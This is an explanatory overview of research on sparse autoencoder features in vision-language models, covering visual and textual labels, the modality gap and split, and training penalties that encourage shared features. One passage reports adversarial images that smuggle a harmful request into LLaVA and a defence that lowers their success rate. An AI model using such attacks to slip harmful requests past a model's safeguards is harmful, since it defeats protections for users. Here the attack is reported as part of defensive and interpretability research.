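# Visual and textual interpretability of sparse autoencoder features in vision-language models: labelling, measurement and trade-offs

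## Sparse autoencoders, vision-language models and the two labels of a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. It reconstructs the larger network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, using a few active units from a very large set. These units are called features, and many of them match something a person can name, such as dogs or the phrase "black and white". In a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, one feature can be active on both. Researchers can then describe it from the images that activate it, the text that activates it, or both. This raises the questions of whether work that improves the image-based descriptions makes the text-based ones worse, and how to measure the two together.

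### How the models handle images and text

Vision-language models come in two main designs, contrastive and generative, and an SAE gets different raw material from each.

OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known contrastive model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its whole input into one vector in a shared space, and the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a text's vector measures how well the two match. CLIP only scores these matches and does not generate text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, and the training objective raises the cosine for those pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N combinations of an image with a text. A batch of 32,768 pairs gives about a billion combinations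 per step.

A generative vision-language model writes text. In LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and produces a vector for each. A trainable matrix then projects each vector into the space where a language model represents its words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the result a short sequence of "visual words". The language model receives these in one sequence with the text tokens (words or pieces of words) of the user's question and writes its answer. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes two stages of training. The first trains only the projection between the frozen image encoder and the frozen language model. The second also trains the language model, using images with questions and answers, so that its own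 layers adapt to pictures.

In CLIP's shared space, an SAE gets one vector per image or caption, so each activating example is a whole image or a whole caption. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, used a later version of LLaVA that divides each image into 24 × 24 patches. Their SAE gets 576 vectors from each image and one from each text token, so they can see which part of an image or which word in a sentence activates a feature.

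### Why single neurons are hard to read

The individual numbers in these vectors are the outputs of the network's neurons. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts and a single concept can be spread over many neurons. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, cite a neuron in Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

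The usual explanation for why one neuron takes part in several concepts, which *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restates, is that networks appear to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap as directions in the same space. If this is right, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few concept directions, and the goal is to recover the full list of directions. SAE research largely rests on this idea, but it remains an assumption.

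### The encoder, the decoder and the Top-K rule

Much of the vision-language work uses the SAE design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models. Three lines define it:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is an activation vector with d numbers in it, and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix E produces one number for each of n features, where n is far larger than d. The Top-K rule keeps the k largest of those numbers and sets the rest to zero. Many versions, including the one in Lanza and colleagues, set negative values to zero first. The result is z, the list of feature activations. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation, sums the results and adds b back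 to give the rebuilt vector x̂. The loss is the squared distance between x̂ and x.

In a toy example, the input has three dimensions, and the autoencoder has four features, k = 2 and no offset. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, which is how Gao and colleagues start their training. The vector to encode is x = (1.3, 1.6, 3.0).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output | After Top-K |
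|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.60 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.06 | 2.06 |

Each encoder output is the dot product of x with the feature's direction; for feature 4 it is 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. The autoencoder keeps features 3 and 4. The decoder computes 3.00 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives (1.236, 1.648, 3.0). The squared error is 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.0064, so the two features reconstruct x almost exactly. With k = 1, the autoencoder would keep only feature 3, the rebuilt vector would be (0, 0, 3), and the squared error would be 4.25.

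Training repeats this over many activation vectors and adjusts E, D and b to reduce the error. Real dictionaries are much larger. Lanza and colleagues' has 131,072 features, of which at most 256 are active on any patch or token. Some features never activate, and researchers call these dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features.

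The loss has no term for meaning or for whether x came from a picture or a word. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and that separate evidence is needed to show whether those features correspond to real structure in the model.

### One feature, two labels

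An SAE's features are numbered but not named, and there are more than 100,000 of them, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give them to an explainer, a separate model that writes a short description of what the inputs have in common. This description is the feature's label, which is visual if the inputs are images and textual if they are texts.

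Lanza and colleagues describe a feature about kayaks. The texts that activate it are mostly answers about people on the water, and the activating tokens are largely pieces of "kayak", "kayaker" and "paddling", with a few unrelated ones such as "ensure". They list the feature as multimodal, which under their rules means that the images also yielded a label and that the two labels agree. It would have only a textual label if it were active on the word but only on scattered, unrelated image patches, and only a visual label if it were active on pictures of kayaks but never on the word. A feature has neither label when it is dead, or when its examples have nothing in common that the explainer can name. Explainers can return no label; Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, for instance, can return a message that it is unable to produce an explanation.

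A feature can also have two unrelated labels. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) shows a feature from the generative model Qwen2.5-VL whose visual label is "pug dog" and whose textual label is "umpire". Calling such a feature multimodal because it has two labels would be misleading, so the stricter definitions also compare the labels.

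SAE labelling began with language models, where the activating examples are already words, and Lanza and colleagues note that most work still deals only with text. When Zhang and colleagues applied automatic labelling to a multimodal model, they wrote their labels from images only. Lanza and colleagues object that this and related work ignored textual concepts or treated them superficially.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) takes the opposite shortcut by naming each feature after the words that activate it most, out of a vocabulary of 98,619. Its model is contrastive, with sparse features built in during training. The paper then compares these words with the images that most activate each feature and finds close agreement for most features, including "dog" and "cat". This method takes little work and evidently succeeds when a feature's words and images agree, but for a feature that responds to pictures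 of pugs and the word "umpire", it would label the pictures "umpire".

### Good features and good labels

A feature is good if its activating examples share one concept, and a label is good if it fits those examples. A feature can be good when its label is bad, and vice versa, but the two qualities are easy to confuse because a clean feature is usually easier to describe.

Gao and colleagues discuss a language-model feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The feature itself is quite clean, but the label "stop" is too broad for it because it also covers "stop the car". The label still scored well on an earlier automatic test, because the test gave a lot of weight to recall (the share of the feature's real activations that the label covers) and too little to precision (the share of the label's predictions that are right). Lanza and colleagues label a feature "Preparation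 and Strategy in Sports", but in the examples they print, it repeatedly activates on the token "turn" in sentences about a baseball player's turn at bat. A narrower label would probably fit this feature better too.

The Inception neuron is the opposite case. "Cat faces and car fronts" would be an accurate label, but the unit is bad because its examples don't belong together, however the label is worded. The shorter label "cat faces" would be wrong because it leaves out half of what the neuron does.

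Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis about when the feature will be active. On their scale, support for a label is weak if it rests only on hand-picked activating examples, moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples, and stronger if its predictions hold for near misses like "stop the car". This scale grades the label, whereas a monosemanticity score measures how similar a feature's activating examples are and can be computed without a label.

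Relabelling a feature changes only its description. Once training ends, E, D and b are fixed, and so is the feature's activation on every image and text, whichever explainer, prompt or examples are used to label it. Liao and colleagues labelled a Big Ben feature in two ways. When a vision-language model described each activating picture and a language model summarised the descriptions, the visual label was "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". When a vision-language model summarised the pictures directly, the output was "no common characteristic". The activating texts led to "Big Ben" both times. The feature was the same in both cases, so a missing visual label is weak evidence that a feature has no visual meaning.

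### Where a trade-off could arise

This separation means that labelling and training raise different questions of harm, because labelling works on a fixed dictionary and training changes it. If each label comes only from its own modality's examples, a better visual label cannot damage the textual one, because the texts and the explainer that describes them stay the same. Damage becomes possible when the explainer receives both modalities. Lanza and colleagues give it the accompanying question and answer when it describes image regions, and the full image when it describes the marked words. The extra context ought to help with a patch of yellow plastic that could be a kayak or a bucket. But if every picture shows a river, the explainer might also label a feature for the word "paddle" as "river scenes". To check for this, the team tested its textual labels with a separate language model that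 receives no images.

Training can do more damage, because it determines what the features are. A shared dictionary has a limited number of features, so one used for a visual texture is unavailable for a turn of phrase. If every patch and token counts equally in the loss, a picture with 576 patches also far outweighs its one-sentence caption. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, find that in contrastive models the image and text directions for one concept often differ. A shared feature has a single direction, so it has to compromise between the two and loses some accuracy. Otherwise the dictionary uses separate features for the concept in images and in text, which researchers call the modality split. An extra training objective that favours images could plausibly make things worse for text or better. Liao and colleagues, who add a penalty that pushes features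 to cover coherent image regions, argue that it helps text too, since a shared feature with cleaner visual activations should also have a cleaner meaning in text.

An average can also hide a real loss. Suppose 100 features have textual labels, and half score 0.9 on some test and half score 0.7, for an average of 0.8. If retraining destroys the weaker half, the average rises to 0.9 even though fifty labelled features are gone. Liao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. At layer 15 of the model, their image-friendly training raises the average text-side monosemanticity of features active in both modalities from 0.869 to 0.881. Meanwhile, the share of such features among those with any label falls from 68.1% to 40.4%, and the share of text-only features falls from 4.7% to 1.5%. The average could have risen because the surviving features became cleaner or because the muddled ones dropped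 out.

Counting rules can also make it look as if there is a loss when there is none. When a feature's two labels disagree, Lanza and colleagues assign it to the modality whose label fits its examples better. If the visual label of such a feature improves, the feature can move from the textual count to the visual count even though its textual label is as good as before.

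## How one dictionary divides its features between images and text

A feature can have both a visual and a textual label only if it is active on both images and text. When researchers train one SAE on both, the share of such features depends on the vision-language model. The share is small in contrastive models, partly because their image and text vectors already lie apart in the shared space.

### The modality gap

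CLIP's training raises the cosine between an image and its caption, so one might expect the two vectors to end up close together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found instead that CLIP's image vectors fill one region of the space and its text vectors another. They call this separation the modality gap and define it as the difference between two averages:

gap = (mean of the image vectors) − (mean of the text vectors)

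This difference had a length of 0.82 on 5,000 image–caption pairs from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so two vectors can be at most 2 apart.

Part of the gap exists before training starts. An encoder tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, even with random weights. In an untrained ResNet, a common image-recognition network, the average cosine similarity between the outputs for two inputs was 0.99. CLIP's two encoders have different random starting weights, so they start with different cones. Liang and colleagues also got separate cones when they ran differently initialised copies of one network on the same data, so the content of images and text isn't needed to explain the separation.

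Contrastive training then preserves the gap because the loss only compares cosine similarities within a batch. A caption can be far from every image and still have a low loss, as long as its own image is the closest. It is less clear whether the gap is a flaw. Widening it improved CLIP's results on several tasks, and Liang and colleagues did not set out to close it.

### Modality split and the modality score

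An SAE trained on both image and text vectors often learns separate features for the same concept in pictures and in captions (the modality split). In Lee and colleagues' example, a photograph of a fighter jet and its caption activate different features for each of the concepts "sky", "jet" and "fighter". They credit *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) with first observing the split.

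Papadimitriou and colleagues studied four models. CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 each pair an image encoder with a text encoder, while AIMv2 learns autoregressively, by predicting the next element of a sequence. The researchers passed COCO through the models to get 600,000 vectors and tried five ways of learning a dictionary from them. They chose BatchTopK, a variant of the Top-K rule that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. It gave slightly better reconstructions than the alternatives for the same number of active features.

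To find out which modality uses a feature, they compute its modality score:

modality score = (mean activation on images) / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

Suppose a feature is active on two of four images, with activations of 2.4 and 1.2, and on one of four captions, with an activation of 0.4. Its mean activation is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 on images and 0.4 / 4 = 0.1 on captions. Its modality score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so the feature is mostly visual. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that its average activation is the same on both. Because each modality is averaged separately, having more captions than images does not by itself shift the score.

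A score of 0.5 is weak evidence that a feature is multimodal in the stricter sense. The feature for pug pictures and the word "umpire" could have that score. The mean also combines how often a feature is active with how strongly, so a feature can score 0.5 while behaving very differently in the two modalities. For example, a feature that is active at 0.1 on every image and at 10 on one caption in a hundred has a mean of 0.1 for both images and captions.

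On all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1, with a smaller group of features around 0.5. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that almost all features belong to a single modality, though they present the distribution as histograms and give no percentage. The division is even sharper when they weight each feature by its energy (its mean activation over the whole dataset), because features that only images or only text activate account for nearly all the energy.

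When only photographs activate a feature, even the best explainer has no texts from which to write a textual label. Naming features after the words that activate them, as *Sparse CLIP* does, would also fail for these features.

### Links between single-modality features

The split does not mean that the dictionary has lost the connection between a picture and its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for pairs of features that work together across modalities, using what they call a bridge score. For an image feature i and a text feature j it is:

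bridge(i, j) = mean of (activation of i on an image × activation of j on its caption) × (cosine between the directions of i and j)

The mean is over matching image–caption pairs. Two features get a high score if they tend to be active on the same pairs and their directions are similar. For example, an image feature for surfboards has high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions. In CLIP, a text feature for "banana" links to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up.

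These examples are convincing, but the score's first factor is a plain product of activations, so two features that are active on almost everything get a high value even if they are unrelated. The cosine only partly corrects for this.

A second test uses each feature's direction as a classifier. The team projected image and text vectors onto the direction and measured how accurately the result separated the two modalities. Many high-energy features had accuracy near 1, which means that their directions largely encode modality. But a substantial number of features, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, were close to 0.5, which means that they are neutral.

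A feature with a neutral direction can still be active on only one modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's selection step. Suppose that pictures of surfboards give a feature an encoder output between 0.3 and 0.5, and captions about surfboards give it an output between 0.4 and 0.6. The two ranges overlap, so the output is a poor guide to modality. But if the SAE keeps the feature only when its output is above 0.5, only captions activate it. A researcher who collected its activating images would find none, even though surfboard pictures brought it close to the cutoff. Some features without a visual label may therefore have visual meaning that the selection step hides.

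### Which features survive retraining

Any comparison of two dictionaries has to account for randomness in training. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 vectors, each with 4,096 features and a different random seed. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched features one to one to make their directions as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarities of the matches. The result, which they call stability, was only 0.16.

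Most of the instability comes from features that are rarely active. The 512 features with the most energy account for about 99% of the total energy, and their stability was 0.92. The other 3,500 or so share the remaining 1%. Some of these are coherent, such as features for yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but they contribute so little to reconstruction that they appear in some runs but not others.

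This seriously complicates the study of trade-offs. A researcher who retrains a dictionary to suit images might find that hundreds of textual features have disappeared, but retraining with only the seed changed might have replaced a similar number. A fair test would therefore need several runs of each kind of training, with common and rare features counted separately.

### Image-dominant and text-dominant units

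Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, measure modality in a slightly different way. Their Modality Dominance Score takes the image's share of the activation within each image–caption pair and then averages the shares:

dominance = mean over pairs of |image activation| / (|image activation| + |text activation|)

The dominance score computes the image's share of the activation for each pair and then averages the shares, whereas the modality score averages the activations first. If a feature's activations are 9 on the image and 1 on the caption in one pair, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the dominance score is 0.5. The modality score is 4.55 / (4.55 + 0.95) = 0.83, because the activation of 9 dominates the means. The dominance score is less sensitive to extreme activations, but it is undefined for a pair on which both activations are zero,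 which is the usual case for a sparse feature.

Yan and colleagues call a unit image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. These cutoffs are relative, so even a model whose units differ only slightly can have units in all three classes.

They checked the classes on the 1,024 output dimensions of a large CLIP model by setting one class of dimensions at a time to zero and training a simple classifier on the rest. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

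| Dimensions removed | Number | Image accuracy | Random control | Text accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.6% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Image-dominant | 426 | 75.0% | 75.7% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Text-dominant | 554 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| Cross-modal | 44 | 76.9% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

The differences go in the expected direction, but they are small. Removing the image-dominant dimensions lowers the score on images by only 0.7 points more than removing the same number at random. The class sizes are also puzzling, because Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal features as the majority, yet the table has 44 of them out of 1,024. For so few scores to lie within one standard deviation of the average, nearly all the others would have to be just outside that range.

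Another experiment, which separates the classes more clearly, used 50 adversarial images that look harmless but carry a harmful request in their CLIP vectors. Attacks on LLaVA with these images succeeded 73.3% of the time. The team then adjusted each image so that a chosen set of dimensions matched those of a benign image. Matching the text-dominant dimensions lowered the success rate to 24.9%, compared with 62.7% for the image-dominant dimensions and 54.3% for a random set. The text-dominant dimensions evidently carry much more of the request's meaning than the image-dominant ones.

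Yan and colleagues also test whether image-dominant features have more coherent images than text-dominant ones. They measure a feature's image coherence by using a separate embedding model to compare the 20 images that most activate it with random images, and they measure text coherence the same way. Visual fidelity is the average image coherence of image-dominant features minus that of text-dominant features, and textual fidelity is the average text coherence of text-dominant features minus that of image-dominant features. For CLIP's own dimensions, both were slightly negative, at −0.007 and −0.017 respectively. For an SAE trained on CLIP's output, they rose to 0.005 and 0.146, so the SAE's features fit their assigned modality better, mainly for text.

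Whether the SAE appears to improve overall coherence for texts at the expense of images depends on the measure. Coherence rose from 0.11 to 0.17 for images and from 0.45 to 0.74 for texts when measured as the relative increase in similarity over random examples. It rose from 0.59 to 0.61 for texts but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 for images when measured as the share of example pairs that are more alike than random pairs. Yan and colleagues did no human study to check which measure is closer to what people see. The SAE was also unusually small, with no more features than CLIP has output dimensions.

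### Patches and tokens inside a language model

There is more evidence of shared features in generative models, where patches and text tokens pass through the same language model.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, which connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, of which an average of five were active on each patch or token. The training data came from 1.2 million captioned images.

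Expert raters then judged 25 SAE features and 50 of the model's own neurons from each layer. For each feature or neuron, a rater saw images and texts from every tenth of its activation range, from weakest to strongest. The rater described the images and the texts separately, or marked either set as uninterpretable, and then decided whether the two descriptions matched. A feature or neuron counted as multimodal only if they did, so the pug and umpire feature would not.

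The raters found both SAE features and neurons highly interpretable throughout the model, with features only slightly more so. A far larger share of the neurons were text-only. The multimodal share of both features and neurons rose from the earlier layers to the later ones. Since the neurons exist without any SAE, the rise probably reflects a change in the model itself. The samples are too small to measure these shares precisely. With 25 features in a layer, a measured share of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

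Other experiments in *Line of Sight* fit this picture. Rajaram and colleagues tried to steer the model toward a different object by adding a direction for that object to the image patches. Directions derived from images worked, especially in the early to middle layers, but directions derived from text did no better than random ones. They also set all the patches to zero, one layer at a time. This was catastrophic in early layers but had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions after layer 12. By then the model has apparently moved the visual information it needs into the text tokens. Many of the shared features may therefore lie in layers where the model no longer uses the patches that activate them.

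*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) adds exploratory evidence from LLaVA 1.5. For each of several object classes, it compares the 1% of SAE features most active for images with the 1% most active for text, and finds overlap for most classes. Two random sets of that size would share about 1% of their members, but features active on almost any input could produce some of the overlap.

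### More patches than words

In generative models, image vectors can far outnumber text vectors, whereas contrastive models have one vector per image or caption. LLaVA-NeXT's base grid has 576 patches, which make up 97% of the vectors with a 20-token caption and 74% with a 200-token one. An SAE that weights every vector equally should therefore devote more features to images, though probably fewer than the number of patches suggests, because neighbouring patches of sky or wall are often nearly identical.

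The most direct evidence that the data mixture matters comes from contrastive models. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures, ranging from five image vectors per text vector to five text vectors per image vector. The modality with more data got more of the features. The high-energy features stayed much the same across all seven mixtures, and most of the change was among the rare features. Even the most uneven of these mixtures is far more balanced than 576 image patches to 20 text tokens.

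Text-only SAEs show a related effect. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that short word sequences are heavily over-represented in the training data of language-model SAEs, which biases the SAEs towards reconstructing them. Reconstruction error is smaller for more common single tokens. One could reasonably expect the same of over-represented image patches, but only by analogy, since the experiment involved no images.

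The evidence is more ambiguous for generative models. Rajaram and colleagues call it imperative to balance the numbers of image and text tokens, but they base this on earlier findings that SAE features depend on the training data. When they replaced the model's patch activations with their own SAEs' reconstructions, its accuracy on visual questions fell only a little. When they replaced the text activations too, accuracy fell almost to chance. They attribute this to the difference between the captions used in training and the multiple-choice questions in the test, so the result is little evidence about the effect of token counts.

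Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They took SAEs trained on language models and trained them further on the activations of the corresponding vision-language models. One version used the whole sequence, one used only the image patches and one used only the text tokens. In the early layers, the whole-sequence and patch-only versions moved further from the original language features than the text-only version did.

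We would expect this if patches dominated the whole-sequence training. But Batra and colleagues offer another explanation, that patches enter the language model with a different distribution from its own word vectors. Features would then have to move to fit the patches even if there were equal numbers of patches and text tokens. Retraining the whole-sequence version with equal numbers would distinguish the two explanations. Until then, the claim that the number of patches tilts a generative model's dictionary towards images is a plausible inference.

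If the pattern from contrastive models carries over, the features lost would mainly be rare textual ones. Losing them would barely change an average weighted by activation, but it would noticeably lower a count of labelled features.

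## Why sharing a feature costs accuracy, and the remedies

Although contrastive training aligns images with their captions, a vision-language model's image and text directions for the same concept often differ. Lee and colleagues trace the modality split to this difference rather than to a failure of the SAE. Some of the remedies researchers have tried reduce reconstruction accuracy, others give up the single dictionary, and one requires training a new vision-language model.

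### Two directions for one concept

Lee and colleagues model an image vector x and the vector y of its caption as two weighted sums:

x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₙφₙ

y = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + … + zₙψₙ

There are n concepts. The strength of concept i is zᵢ, and most strengths are zero in any one input. The unit vectors φᵢ and ψᵢ are the directions of concept i in images and in text. An image and its caption have the same strengths, but φᵢ and ψᵢ may differ. Lee and colleagues call this difference cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

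Nobody can observe these directions, so the team trained one SAE on the image vectors from COCO and another on the caption vectors, and used the decoder columns as estimates. For every pairing of an image feature with a text feature, they computed the correlation between the two activations across matching image–caption pairs. A high correlation suggests that both features represent the same concept. They then measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions, which is 1 minus their cosine, so identical directions score 0 and perpendicular ones score 1.

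The test covered CLIP, SigLIP2 and two other CLIP-style models, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP. In all four, feature pairs with higher correlations had smaller distances, but the distances were not close to zero even at correlations of 0.8 or more. Larger versions of the models gave the same result. In CLIP, for example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42 (a cosine similarity of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees). A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50.

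Some of this distance could be estimation error. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that rarely active features change when an SAE is retrained on the same data, so two SAEs trained only on images would also disagree somewhat. That disagreement would be a baseline for the distances between images and text. A correlation can also pair related but different concepts, such as pictures of a baseball game and the word "bat".

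Lee and colleagues suggest one reason why contrastive training might leave the directions apart. Training raises the similarity between an image and its caption, and each concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to its average squared strength. Training would therefore push the directions together strongly for common concepts but only weakly for rare ones. If so, sharing a feature could reduce accuracy most for rare concepts.

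The team also proves that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept has different directions in images and in text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. A photograph usually has details that its caption leaves out, and these would separate the two vectors even if every shared concept had a single direction.

### Why reconstruction favours the split

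Lee and colleagues then ask which dictionary gives the lowest reconstruction loss. For the proofs, they simplify the SAE so that only one feature is active on each input, the encoder and decoder share the matrix W, and there are no offsets. They also assume concepts are so rare that an input almost never contains two.

Their Corollary 1 covers an SAE with at least 2n features, enough for every image direction and every text direction. Apart from terms that become negligible as concepts get rarer, the lowest loss comes from

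W = [φ₁ … φₙ  ψ₁ … ψₙ  0 … 0]

with the columns in any order. Each direction has its own column, so the SAE reconstructs every single-concept input exactly. The loss contains no reward for putting φᵢ and ψᵢ in the same column, and doing so would add error whenever they differ. A well-trained SAE with enough features should therefore split its concepts by modality.

Theorem 1 covers an SAE with m features where m is less than 2n. This can happen even in a large dictionary, because many features may be dead. Some directions then have to share a column, and the best way to group them maximises

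λmax(group 1) + λmax(group 2) + … + λmax(group m)

For each group, λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices θθᵀ over the group's directions θ, with each matrix weighted by its concept's average squared strength when the concept is present. The matching eigenvector is the group's column, the single direction that preserves the most squared length across the group. Some error remains unless the directions in each group lie on one line.

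This grouping depends on the directions' angles and strengths, not on their meaning. If the image directions for baseball and softball had a cosine of 0.8, merging them would lose 10% of each one's squared length, compared with 21% for merging the image and text directions for baseball. An SAE that was short of features would therefore merge the image directions for the two sports before it merged the image and text directions for baseball, so shrinking the dictionary does not reliably fix the modality split.

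### What a shared column loses

The 21% comes from an illustrative calculation, based on the baseball pair, that does not appear in Lee and colleagues' paper. In this calculation, two directions of length 1, with a cosine of 0.58 between them, must share one column of length 1. Each direction loses a share of its squared length equal to 1 minus the squared cosine between it and the column.

| Position of the shared column | Image loss | Text loss |
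|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two directions | 21% | 21% |
| On the image direction | 0% | 66% |
| Best position if images carry 90% of the training weight | 0.3% | 61% |

If the column lies midway between the image and text directions, its squared cosine with each is (1 + 0.58)/2 = 0.79, so the loss is 0.21 for each. If the column follows the image direction, the text loss is 1 − 0.58² = 0.66. In the third case, the best column is the top eigenvector of 0.9φφᵀ + 0.1ψψᵀ, which is only about 3 degrees from the image direction.

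Training would produce this lopsided column rather than the midpoint because its weighted average loss is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 61%, or about 6%, compared with 21% at the midpoint. The overall reconstruction error would look good even though the text side lost most of its accuracy. An SAE with spare features could avoid the problem by giving text its own column.

The same arithmetic would apply to a generative model with more image patches than text tokens, if its directions also differ. Lee and colleagues tested only contrastive models and left models such as LLaVA to future work.

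### A penalty for using different features

One remedy is to make the split expensive during training. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruct each image and its caption together and add a penalty to the two reconstruction losses:

penalty = λ × sum over features of √(a² + b²)

Here a is a feature's activation on the image, b is its activation on the caption, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the image activates one feature at 1 and the caption activates another at 1, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same feature at 1, the sum is √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller when the image and caption share a feature.

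During training, Kaushik and colleagues also switch off the same random set of features for an image and its caption before the Top-K step, so that Top-K selects from the same remaining features for both. They give images and text separate offsets, which can account for a constant difference between the two modalities without using any features.

In their Proposition 1, Lee and colleagues work out what the penalty does to a single concept whose directions have cosine ρ. There are three possible solutions. For a concept with strength 1, their total costs are:

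- separate columns: 2λ
- one column at the midpoint: (1 − ρ) + λ√(1 + ρ)
- no active feature at all: 2

For the baseball pair, the costs are as follows, with the cheapest solution in bold.

| λ | Separate columns | Shared column | No active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.60** | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | **1.43** | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.31 | **2.00** |

A penalty λ below 0.57 therefore has no effect on this concept, one between 0.57 and 1.26 merges the two directions at a loss of 21% each, and one above 1.26 removes the concept from the dictionary. When the strength z varies, the two thresholds are (1 − ρ)E[z²] / ((2 − √(1 + ρ))E[z]) and √(1 + ρ)E[z²] / E[z], where E is the average.

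Kaushik and colleagues tested the method on CLIP vectors from about three million captioned images. To measure how well image and text activations agree, they classified each ImageNet picture by comparing its feature activations with those of the class names. Accuracy was 30.3% with a standard SAE, 35.4% with the penalty, and 37.3% with both the penalty and masking. All three are far below the 68.6% reached with CLIP's original vectors.

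They also counted how many features were active on at least one image or at least one caption in a set of 10,000 pairs. The next table shows the counts for an SAE trained on CLIP's COCO vectors and for one trained on SigLIP2.

| Dictionary | Image only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, penalty and masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
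| SigLIP2, standard | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, penalty and masking | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |

The additional shared features came from different places in the two models. In CLIP, the number of image-only features fell by about 1,500, while in SigLIP2 most of the gain came from previously dead features. The number of text-only features hardly changed in either model. This is mildly reassuring for the textual side, but a single activation on each modality is enough to count a feature as shared, and the counts can't show whether the text-only features still represent the same concepts.

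Sharing clearly improved the names given to features. The team trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, then found the dictionary features that contributed most to its decision. They named each feature after the word or phrase whose CLIP vector was closest to the feature's direction. The top names included "blonde woman" and "young blonde" with the group-sparse dictionary. With the standard one, they included "cactus" and "heron", because a text vector is a poor guide to naming a feature that only images activate.

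### A reward for matching activations

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from a statistical assumption. If a concept is truly shared, they argue, its average squared activation should be the same on images as on text. They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption and turn it into a training objective:

loss = reconstruction loss − β × (average cosine between an image's activations and its caption's)

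This objective is stricter than the assumption because the cosine is high only when an image and its own caption activate the same features to similar degrees. Two features can have equal average energy without being active on the same pairs.

In Proposition 2, Lee and colleagues analyse a simplified version that replaces the cosine with the plain product of the activations. Separate columns are best until the weight reaches 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.53 for the baseball pair. Above that weight, the two directions share the midpoint column and each loses (1 − ρ)/2 of its squared length, again 21%. Dropping the concept is never best under this penalty, unlike under the group-sparse penalty.

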